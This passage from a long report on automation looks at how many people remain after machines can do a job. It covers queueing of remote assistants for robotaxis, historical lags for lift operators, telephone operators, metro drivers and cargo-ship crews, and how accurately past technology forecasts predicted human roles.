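The ceiling assumes that each request arrives just as the assistant finishes the last. Real requests arrive at random, so sometimes three come at once and sometimes none do, and the assistant can't use idle time to work ahead. The table keeps the same averages of 60 and 2 minutes but lets both times vary randomly, using exponential distributions, the usual simple assumption in queueing theory.

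| Cars per assistant | Time the assistant is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 46 seconds |
| 15 | 47% | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes |
| 31 | 89% | 8 minutes |

If the assistant handled the theoretical maximum of 31 cars, a car that needed two minutes of help would wait eight minutes for it to start, and on average more than four cars would be waiting or receiving help. To keep the average wait below a minute, the assistant could take only 11 cars, about a third of the maximum.

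Sharing the work recovers much of the loss. If ten assistants answer requests from a common pool of 200 cars, each still has 20 cars on average, but the wait falls from 2.5 minutes to about five seconds because all ten are rarely busy at once. This is a good reason for Waymo to return its agents to a general pool after each request instead of assigning each agent a group of cars. For the same reason, a small pilot service will need more people per car than a large one with the same software.

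In a planning model in DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), the French transport ministry assumes that each remote intervention takes three minutes and requires at least two operators, so that one can watch the fleet while the other helps a vehicle. The whole service stops when every operator is busy, so avoiding queues and stoppages means paying more operators to wait. In a simpler version of the model, the ministry tried ratios of one to ten vehicles per supervisor, far below Waymo's.

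Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty, or 43 cars per agent, but not all the cars are on the road at once. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, four million miles a week would keep about 1,600 cars moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. Neither number is the most an agent could handle, because Waymo presumably keeps some spare capacity.

Each increase in the number of cars per assistant saves less money than the one before. Going from two cars per assistant to four saves a quarter of a wage per car, while going from 20 to 40 saves only a fortieth. This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that costs were very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, and why they thought firms would reach economies of scale quickly. A company whose assistants already handle dozens of cars each has little financial reason to eliminate its remaining assistants.

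Pooling works only if the cars' problems are unrelated. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that answers came late and stopped cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service.

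The formula shows how quickly this can happen. Ten assistants who spend two minutes on each request can together answer five a minute. If they serve 200 cars, and a power cut means that each car needs help again ten minutes after its last answer instead of an hour, requests will soon arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. Once the queue has built up, each request will take about half an hour from start to finish.

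Staffing for such a day would mean paying people who had almost nothing to do the rest of the time. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it can bring in more staff or take cars out of service when its remote team is overstretched. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began updating its cars with information about power cuts so they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests for help.

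## How long do people stay after a machine can do their job?

Robotaxis are too new to show how long taxi drivers will keep working alongside them. Lifts, telephone exchanges and metro trains have longer histories, and in each case people kept doing the work for years after a machine could. The removal lag is the length of that delay.

The start and end of the delay are hard to date because the first device may do only part of the job, and a few workers may stay for decades after most of the others have left. The table gives the first working machine, the period when it came into wide use, and the time by which most of the workers had left. It includes cargo ships, although their owners are still trying to remove the crews.

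| Job | First working machine | First wide use | Most of the people gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift operator, United States | 1892 (push buttons); 1950 (lift with no operator) | 1950s | About 1967 |
| Telephone operator, AT&T | 1889 (invention); 1919 (AT&T's first dial telephones) | About 1930 | By 1940 for connecting local calls; after 1970 for operators as a whole |
| Metro driver, worldwide | 1981 | 2010s | Not by 2023, when 9% of metro length was driverless |
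| Crew of a short-range cargo ship, Norway | 2022 at the earliest | Not yet | Not yet |

### Lift operators

Push buttons replaced only part of a lift operator's job. The operator also worked the doors and brought the car level with the landing, where passengers could fall if they misjudged the gap. The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first lift without an operator, in Dallas, to 1950.

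The United States had 87,000 lift operators in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*. If the decline was even through the 1960s, the number fell to half its 1950 level in about 1967. That is a lag of about 17 years from the Dallas lift, or 75 from the first push buttons. The shorter figure is fairer, because a lift with buttons but no automatic doors could not do the operator's whole job.

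Passengers were slow to trust the new lifts. Lee Gray, quoted by Gizmodo, described people who "walked in and looked and walked right back out". Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike by New York's operators as the turning point. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. It may have made owners keener to automate, but Nichols dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, and the census shows no fall in the number of operators until after that year.

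Savings on wages eventually gave owners a strong reason to switch to automatic lifts. In the 1960s the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 lifts. Its managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years, according to Real Time 1960s, a website of period news. To do so, they would have to save about $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed. The national decline in operators took decades, but a single building could lose most of its operators in one refit.

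Passengers began selecting floors themselves, and some of the operator's other work moved to the lobby. The doorman of one Manhattan building watched the lifts on television screens, and he told a reporter that he had thrown out a man he did not recognise.

Old equipment kept a few operators in work much longer. One lift in Chicago's Fine Arts Building, which opened in 1898, had an operator until 2024. By then parts were scarce and the only person who could repair it was about to retire, according to WGLT's *The up and down lives of Bloomington's indoor chauffeurs* (2024).

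### Telephone operators

A telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch to do this job in 1889. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators still made up more than half of its staff. AT&T replaced its last operator-run exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took 89 years. For roughly the first thirty years, AT&T's machines were not good enough. Trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings, and the machines matched operators for speed and accuracy only in the late 1910s. That part of the delay came from slow development, so it should not count towards the removal lag. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service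 reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

AT&T also had to change much of its business before the switches were useful. Its operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Automatic service needed new telephones, directories and accounting, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a numbered dial. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the digits and had callers dial the first letters of the name.

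Small towns had less to gain from the machines. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers already have more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that switching costs rise with the number of possible connections. If each one costs c with operators and c′ with machines, automation saves about (c − c′)Q²/2. It pays when that exceeds the fixed cost F of the equipment, which means that

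Q > √(2F/(c − c′)).

A town with a tenth of a city's subscribers would save only a hundredth as much. If running costs stayed the same, the equipment would have to become a hundred times cheaper before it was worth installing there.

The squared term probably exaggerates the difference, because operators handle the calls people make rather than every possible call. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the United States grew tenfold, but calls grew only sixfold and the industry's workforce fivefold. Automation had held down the workforce by 1937, so these figures are inconclusive. But larger cities were clearly more likely to automate. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest.

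Some of AT&T's small competitors were an exception. They installed Strowger's switches early in rural exchanges, where they struggled to staff a switchboard day and night.

According to its records, AT&T finally automated because manual service was complex, operators were scarce and wages were rising. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, a sign of a tight labour market, did not switch sooner. Employment is only a rough guide to wages, but the result suggests that AT&T's own growth was a stronger reason to automate than tight labour markets were. One estimate from 1930 was that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

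A typical small city switched to dialling overnight. Customers received new telephones and lessons in dialling, and at a set time engineers connected the lines to the machine. The number of operators fell by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer, but their estimate was for local service in large cities. The measured fall is for smaller cities and includes operators who handled long-distance calls and enquiries. Telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but their total workforce in these cities fell by about 30%.

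Nationally, the number of telephone operators fell in the 1930s but later grew well past its earlier level. The census recorded 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940, 372,000 in 1960 and 420,000 in 1970. By then, local calls in most places no longer needed an operator, but Americans were making many more calls, and some still required one. Many operators also worked outside the telephone industry, which employed fewer than 190,000 of the 249,000 in 1930. Many of the others presumably ran switchboards in offices and hotels. A forecaster in 1930 could have correctly predicted that machines would connect most local calls within ten years and still wrongly concluded that the country would soon need few operators.

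In 1940, witnesses at congressional hearings on unemployment raised the prospect that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years, but it took another 38 years.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual women through successive censuses. Ten years after a city automated its telephone exchanges, its former operators were more likely than comparable women to have lower-paid work or no job. But young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to find work as before, mostly in offices and services.

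AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might explain some of its slowness, but other countries took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show whether competition would have sped up the change.

### Metro drivers

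Driverless urban lines opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981 and in Lille, France, in 1983. By the end of 2018 there were 64 fully automatic lines in 42 cities, according to the International Association of Public Transport's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). Nearly a quarter of the world's metro systems had at least one such line. But driverless lines still made up only 9% of total metro length by 2023, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. Whether driverless trains were in "wide use" therefore depends on whether one counts cities or track.

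In its 2020 report, UITP expected the 1,026 km of driverless line to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to their schedules. The actual figure was 1,686 km. An earlier UITP forecast, covered in the International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was more accurate. Railway Pro's *Study* gives a later total of more than 2,300 km. The 2020 forecast relied on builders' planned opening dates, and construction projects often run late.

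Most of the growth in driverless metros has come from new lines, whose designers could leave out the driver's cab and put doors along the platform edge to keep people off the track. These lines never had drivers, so no driver lost a job on them. The driverless share of the world's metros can therefore rise for years while the number of drivers stays the same.

Converting an old line is harder, because the operator must replace trains and signals and alter the platforms while passengers keep using the line. Paris did this with Line 1, which dates from 1900, and ran it entirely without drivers from the end of 2012, about thirty years after Kobe and Lille. The operator, RATP, negotiated the change with its unions, and the line's drivers moved to other lines or into supervisory jobs.

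In London, an intermediate stage in which trains largely drive themselves but still carry staff has lasted for decades. Trains on the Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, but a member of staff still sits in the cab, works the doors and starts the train. The Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers' cabs since 1987, but each train carries an attendant who can drive it if necessary.

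### Cargo ships

In May 2017 the fertiliser company Yara and the technology company Kongsberg announced the *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship meant to eventually sail without a crew. According to Kongsberg Maritime's *YARA and KONGSBERG enter into partnership*, the ship would sail with a crew in late 2018, be operated remotely in 2019 and be fully autonomous from 2020. When Yara ordered the ship in 2018, Kongsberg Maritime's *YARA selects Norwegian shipbuilder VARD for zero-emission vessel Yara Birkeland* gave 2022 as the new date for full autonomy.

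The Yara Birkeland entered service in April 2022 with five people aboard. About eighteen months later it still had a crew, and its project manager expected it to be autonomous within two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. Aasen's *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland* reported that the crew had fallen to three and that Kongsberg was aiming for crewless sailing in 2025. Forecasts made from 2017 to 2023 consistently put crewless sailing two to four years away, but in February 2026 there was still a team on the bridge, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

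The crew is leaving one role at a time, much as airliner crews did. The chief engineer moved ashore first because the job was already mostly watching automatic systems. Regulators allowed an engineer on land to look after one ship in July 2025 and two in October, and a trial with three began in February 2026. By June 2026, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, one chief engineer in a control centre was overseeing the *Yara Birkeland* and two cargo ferries, *Marit* and *Therese*. The people running the project hope to move the navigator next and then the captain. *Marit* was designed to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but it still carried two people.

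Safety rules are part of the reason. Norwegian law has required people on the bridge, and international rules for crewless cargo ships are only now taking shape. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a voluntary code that took effect in July 2026, and it expects a binding version to come into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Even then, each ship will have a master responsible for it, though the master may be ashore. *Kongsberg steps up autonomous shipping project with ‘chief-to-shore’ approval* (Blair, 2024) also mentions resistance over safety and job losses.

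The technology may be an obstacle as well as the rules. Aasen reported that the ship could navigate by itself but was not yet safe enough to sail without people, and SINTEF describes both the technology and the regulations as immature. If the ship still cannot do the whole job, its removal lag has not begun. If it could do the job in 2022, the lag is already more than four years.

A smaller Norwegian vessel, the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1*, went uncrewed much faster. It surveys the seabed and inspects offshore equipment, and its designers left out crew quarters. A support vessel accompanied it at first, but in 2025 regulators let it sail alone after extensive risk assessments, according to Kongsberg's *Remote control*. By May 2026 it was inspecting gas installations between Britain and Norway, with its crew working ashore. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK Norway collaboration enables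 vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls it "fully autonomous", but SINTEF presents it as a remotely operated ship that needs 75% fewer crew than the vessels it replaces.

### Are long lags the rule?

*Reach Remote 1* and the new metro lines suggest that people can disappear quickly when a machine is designed without a place for them. The lag is longer when an owner has to change equipment that already works, though much of that time can be spent waiting for the decision to replace it. Once AT&T converted an exchange or a landlord refitted a building, many of the operators left almost at once. A forecast for one workplace can therefore correctly predict a sudden change but be wrong by decades about when it will happen.

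Some whole occupations have also shrunk quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross cite automatic washers and dryers as machines that took over a self-contained task and needed few other changes. Bendix began selling an automatic washing machine to American households in 1937. The census counted 203,000 laundresses in private households in 1940 and 76,000 in 1950. This 63% fall suggests a lag of roughly ten years. But the number had been falling since 1910, when it was 513,000, and wartime factories offered better-paid work, so the machine was only one cause. As with lifts and telephones, the customer took over part of the job, here loading the machine.

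Feigenbaum and Gross also point to hybrid maize, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without reorganising their work. These examples are good evidence that a technology can spread fast when little else has to change. They are weaker evidence of how long people stay after a machine can do their job, because none of them replaced a person working at a machine.

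The four main cases are here because they are well documented, which probably favours long lags. AT&T kept detailed records of a change that lasted most of a century, and the repeated delays to the *Yara Birkeland* attracted reporters. A job that vanished in two years would have left less to study. There is also a bias towards short lags, because jobs that people still hold, such as those of airline pilots and radiologists, have no completed lag to measure. Occupations rarely disappear completely. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, that of lift operator, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017).

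The cases suggest that a large workforce using expensive equipment stays for between about 15 years and more than 40 after the first machine that can do the whole job. Lift operators are near the bottom of that range, while metro drivers have already lasted more than 40 years. AT&T took about twenty years to automate more than half of its network, and thirty years after that the country had more telephone operators. There are too few cases to calculate an average lag or to rule out a lag of less than ten years, particularly where the machine is cheap and the task is self-contained.

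## Is there a measured bias, or only memorable examples?

Clarke's relay stations, the 1957 White Paper and Mabus's last crewed fighter are well known partly because the forecasts were wrong. Writers seldom retell forecasts that correctly predicted how many people would be present and where. Famous cases can show how forecasters go wrong, but measuring how often they do requires scoring a set of old forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes. Researchers have scored technology forecasts this way several times since the 1970s. None of the reviews below separately scored predictions of where people would be, what they would do or how often, so they provide only indirect evidence about forecasts of human roles.

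### Are effects harder to predict than machines?

The closest thing to a direct test is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The difference was statistically significant, but not necessarily large. "Effects" is also a much broader category than people's roles. It would include both a prediction that radio would end war and a prediction that dial telephones would put operators out of work.

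Wise found that people with technical expertise predicted little better than anyone else, and that specialists had no advantage in their own field. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. So neither asking a specialist nor assuming that everybody will keep their job looks like a reliable way to correct a forecast.

A newer set of scores allows a similar comparison. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the research firm Arb collect predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction. It marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and noted whether it concerned only what technology could do or also how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky's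 *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives totals for all predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and for the purely technological ones among them. Subtracting the second set of totals from the first gives the totals for predictions that also involved the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
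| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

The table leaves out ambiguous predictions. Counting them all as wrong changes the bottom row to 42% and 31%, and counting them all as right changes it to 59% and 44%, so a gap remains either way. But Clarke made more than two-thirds of the predictions, and the gap in his alone is small enough that it could be due to chance. Three men who wrote science fiction in the same decades are also a narrow sample of forecasters.

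Both comparisons suggest that people forecast technology more accurately than its consequences. Neither shows a bias, because the results don't give the direction of the errors. Forecasters could have predicted dates for removing people that were too early as often as too late.

### What a review counts as correct

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate them. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field.

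In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that eight experts graded each of 100 forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 did. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept odds of up to five to one. Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83% likely, which would make them very overconfident.

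The panel's four favourite forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Neither forecast covered staffing, so the panel would have had no reason to mark Kahn and Wiener down if they had also believed that computers would leave offices without staff, or that engineers would live on the satellites, as Clarke had.

A review of military forecasts shows how a scoring rule can leave out the role of people. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

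A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically advanced country had built the system and qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally. Under this rule, the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned could count as entirely true even if every tank in every regular unit still had a crew. Kott and Perconti print eight assessments of that statement, of which six are full marks, one is 0.7 and one is zero.

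Kott and Perconti had a good reason for the rule. Armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon, and the two wanted to assess technology forecasts separately from political ones. The rule helps a manager deciding what research to fund, but it doesn't require the machine to be in use, and a forecast of people's roles can't be tested until it is. They also left out forecasts of how armies would operate in 2020, which probably included many of the statements about soldiers' jobs. Another of their statements concerns "a robotic (unmanned?) ground vehicle" used as a scout, and the question mark suggests it was unclear even whether anyone would be on board.

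Forecasts about sensing and collecting information scored 0.95 on average, while those about platforms, meaning the vehicles and aircraft that move soldiers and equipment, scored 0.66. Across broader categories, 38 statements about information technology averaged 0.87 and 43 about physical systems averaged 0.65. The pattern matches Albright's and is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 under a stricter definition of a valid forecast). But it compares types of technology, so it doesn't show how accurate forecasts about human roles were. The platform group mixed uncrewed tanks and scouts with hydrogen-powered vehicles, exoskeletons and a combat vehicle that would travel without touching the ground.

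### The same forecasts under different rules

Kott and Perconti's result depends on how they measure accuracy. The average score was 0.76, but 81% of the statements scored at least half the maximum. The share that were right is 89% if a statement only had to point towards a field where research has advanced and continues.

Timing rules matter even more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2020, that means between 2011 and 2029. A machine that arrived in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, while one that arrived in 2027 would pass this test but fail theirs. In an earlier study by Mullins's firm, which used the same 30% rule, only 14% of technology forecasts that looked eleven or more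 years ahead were successful. That study and Kott and Perconti's also examined different forecasts, so the difference between 14% and 76% cannot all come from the rules.

Averaging can also produce odd results. If seven of Albright's eight experts had graded a forecast "Okay" and the eighth "Not Yet", the average would have been 2.125 and the forecast would have failed, even though all but one expert thought it had come true.

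The sharpest dispute over grading concerns Arb's scores. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine", because about 44% of their predictions were right and many were far from obvious. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* notes that such scoring is debated and points to the programmer Dan Luu, who graded a different group. Luu took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions as strictly as the wording allowed. Most of the futurists were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that were due. Of those Luu could score, Patrick Dixon got 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. An associate of Kurzweil's had cited the same list of predictions as evidence of 86% accuracy. Karnofsky, relying on other people's grading of a different set, put Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

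Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the count instead of counting them as misses. Luu also argues that Arb gave credit for passages that predicted nothing, such as a string of questions about whether computers would make sport dull. The first objection can't explain much of the difference, because counting all 69 of Arb's ambiguous cases as wrong would lower the writers' score only from 44% to 37%. Luu accepts that the writers did better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list. Most of the difference must therefore come from whose predictions were graded and what counted as a prediction.

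Both men's conclusions have weaknesses. Karnofsky was defending the value of long-range forecasts about AI, so he had a reason to find the record respectable. Luu graded alone and stopped about halfway through Kaku's book. They disagree about the accuracy of forecasts in general. Scores for forecasts of whether humans would stay physically in the loop would depend even more on the grading rules, as Brooks's argument over the meaning of "driverless" showed.

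### How famous failures distort a sample

Suppose forecasters have made 1,000 predictions about people's roles and half were wrong. If writers later retell 20% of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones, they will retell 100 failures and 10 successes. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that forecasters are wrong 91% of the time.

Real collections can lead to this mistake. *Eighty-two named predictions* (Cuth, 2026) gathers confident, dated predictions, most of which failed, and concludes that people in technology consistently underestimate how long things take. Mullins instead started from sixteen whole documents, including *The Year 2000* and a 1964 forecasting study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and extracted 769 forecasts. These forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is evidence against a general habit of optimism,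 but Mullins measured timing by comparing predicted and actual dates. Events that never happened have no actual date, so the comparison probably left out the most optimistic forecasts.

Selection can also distort the apparent direction of error. People publish forecasts that a job will disappear because that is news. A landlord who assumed in 1950 that lifts would have operators for another thirty years had no reason to tell anyone, so that mistaken forecast left no record. Written forecasts may therefore make it look as if people nearly always stay longer than expected, even if unwritten forecasts often expected them to stay longer than they did.

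A review that scores only what forecasters wrote will always miss developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count such technologies. The equivalent for human roles would be a job that nobody foresaw, such as closing a robotaxi door that a passenger left open.

### A study that would measure the bias

Such a study would need complete documents, chosen before anyone checked how their forecasts turned out. Mullins's collection is a good start. Its analysts recorded each forecast's method, time frame, origin, geographic focus, publication type and subject, but nothing about what people would do. Coders could add the place, task and frequency of human input. The three examples below show how little a forecast may contain.

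| Forecast | Place | Task | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's relay station, 1945 | Living aboard | Science; nothing stated for the transmitters | Not stated |
| Ralph Peters's tank for 2020, from a novel of 1991 | Crew of three in the front of the hull | Observing through sensors | Not stated |
| Michael O'Hanlon's unmanned tank for 2020, from a book of 2000 | Not in the tank | Not stated | Not stated |

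The last two come from Kott and Perconti's list. Coders would have to treat "not stated" as missing information. If they read it as "nobody involved", O'Hanlon's forecast about the inside of a tank would become a forecast that no one would control the tank from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and the problem will be worse for details the forecaster cared little about.

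A second group of coders, who had not seen the forecasts, would record where people actually were at the deadline, what they did and how often. They would also list every job the system needed, to catch the ones nobody had forecast. Only machines in use would count. The researchers could then compare how often people stayed longer or did more than forecast with how often they left sooner or did less. Without bias, the two kinds of error should be about equally common.

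Distinguishing a bias from chance requires a large number of errors. If 13 of 20 errors were in the direction of people staying, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With 65 of 100, the same proportion, the probability falls to about 0.4%.

Mullins could verify 435 of 761 usable forecasts, or 57%. If a tenth of forecasts mention a human role, half of the machines in those forecasts come into use, and half of the role forecasts are wrong, a collection the size of Mullins's would produce about 11 usable errors. At that rate, a study would need about 7,000 forecasts to find 100 errors. The three fractions are guesses.

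Language models could make that practical. Spicer tested two OpenAI models on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The better model found ten of them and gave seven the same score as Arb. Its count of predictions varied from 12 to 17 between runs, so people would have to check the extraction as well as the scores. Newer models would presumably do better. But collecting the old texts took five of the eight person-weeks Arb spent on its project, and Spicer expected models to speed up that part only slightly.

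## Which errors of reasoning explain the misjudgements?

Wise found that people predicted technology more accurately than its effects, but that result does not explain the difference. Mindell offers one explanation in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, where he blames three myths. The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell thinks instead that automation usually makes a task more complex and often adds work or moves it elsewhere. The myth of full autonomy is that a robot can operate entirely on its own.

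All three of Mindell's myths lead forecasters to expect people to leave sooner than they do. The myths fit the mistakes of those who imagined a Predator without a ground station and of executives who promised driverless cars without mentioning remote staff. They cannot explain why Clarke put a crew on his relay stations or why the Air Force planned one for MOL, since those forecasters expected people where the work turned out not to need them. Six narrower errors, some of which overlap with the myths, explain both kinds of mistake.

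### Holding other technologies fixed

One error is to imagine a new machine in a world that otherwise stays the same. The direction of the mistake depends on which other technology changes. If that technology could do people's work, the forecaster predicts that people will be needed for longer than they are. Clarke later said he gave his space stations a crew because he had equipped them with the vacuum tubes of 1945.

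Forecasters predict the removal of people too early when they overlook improvements in another technology that makes people more useful. Sandys compared future ground-to-air missiles with the fighters of 1957, but fighters then acquired guided missiles of their own. Engineers who expected underwater vehicles to work entirely alone did not allow for better communications, which made it more worthwhile to keep a person in contact with the vehicle.

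The *Yara Birkeland* is an exception, because no unexpected invention upset its owners' plan. In 2017 they intended to sail it without a crew from 2020, but the ship's navigation system and the rules for crewless shipping took longer than they had hoped.

The evidence for this error comes only from historical cases, and such evidence is easy to find in hindsight because every forecaster fails to foresee some technology, including those whose forecasts come true.

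### Forgetting the remote link

Some forecasters compare a crewed machine with one that nobody controls, and overlook remote control. If they doubt that the machine can work alone, they assume people must be on board, as the oil companies did in 1973 when they planned crewed capsules on the seabed, and can overestimate how many people will work at the machine. If they trust the machine, they predict that nobody will be needed anywhere, and can underestimate how many people the system as a whole will need.

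Mindell (2015) describes in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* how many people an uncrewed vehicle could involve. Jason, an undersea robot he worked on from the late 1980s, had just enough computing power to switch its lights, instruments and thrusters on and off and do some housekeeping. Even when it held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was controlling it. The control room on deck had a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and someone to log the data. The chief scientist sat behind the pilot, and there was room for ten or twenty others.

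Psychologists have found a similar blind spot in experiments with fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. According to *Fault trees*, people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". When an experimenter removes a branch, its probability ought to move to the branch for all other causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that only part of it does. One reason is that people judge a cause less likely when they cannot easily think of it.

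Suppose a forecaster thinks a future oilfield has a 50% chance of being run remotely, a 30% chance of having workers on the seabed and a 20% chance of running itself. If a questionnaire lists only the last two options and "some other arrangement", the forecaster should give that third answer 50%. The experiments suggest that the forecaster would give it less and overrate the other two. This is an analogy, because the experiments asked about the causes of faults, not where people would work.

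Listing more options can also distort a forecast. *Fault trees* found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, so a forecaster who lists teleoperation, supervision and remote assistance separately might give remote work too high a probability.

Minsky's forecast was wrong for the opposite reason. He considered the remote link but expected far too much of it, predicting a remote-controlled economy by the twenty-first century.

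### Assuming a fixed march to autonomy

One error is what Mindell calls the myth of linear progress. Forecasters put crewed, remote and autonomous machines in order, then treat each kind as obsolete once the next one works. They usually predict that people will leave sooner than they do, and they overlook the possibility that several arrangements will last side by side. Quional's *Book Review* of Mindell's work gives the example of the *Titanic*, where the remotely operated Jason Jr. explored the wreck alongside the crewed submersible Alvin. Some explorers argued that underwater archaeology required people to be physically present, and the field made room for both methods.

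Scales of automation encourage this error. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) quote a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force complained that people were reading Sheridan's levels of automation as increasingly difficult steps and building development plans around them. It recommended that the Pentagon stop debating the definitions of the levels. The task force based this recommendation on evidence from several organisations and its members' judgement, not on an experiment.

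A forecaster who expected driving to pass gradually from people to machines would have been right about Mars rovers. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that NASA did not fully use its early rovers' ability to act by themselves, because a failure would have cost so much. Instead, a large team of engineers directed them closely. Perseverance later drove most of its distance without such direction, though scientists still chose where it went.

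### Judging a job by its routine part

The routine part of a job is the easiest to observe and to describe to an engineer. When a machine can do that part, a forecaster may conclude that the machine can do the whole job, and so expect people to leave sooner than they do. In 1940, witnesses told Congress that telephone service might soon be completely mechanised, but operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries.

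Written procedures can mislead forecasters in the same way, because a forecaster who relies on them will miss how people adjust their work to the circumstances. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation all depend on these adjustments, although engineers often treat them as faults to control.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, that designers who distrust operators try to remove them but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and must usually also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

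Taking over is difficult because automation has removed the practice operators need to do it well. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few adjustments. Without regular use that skill fades, and the operator may make the plant swing above and below its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, so the operator may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

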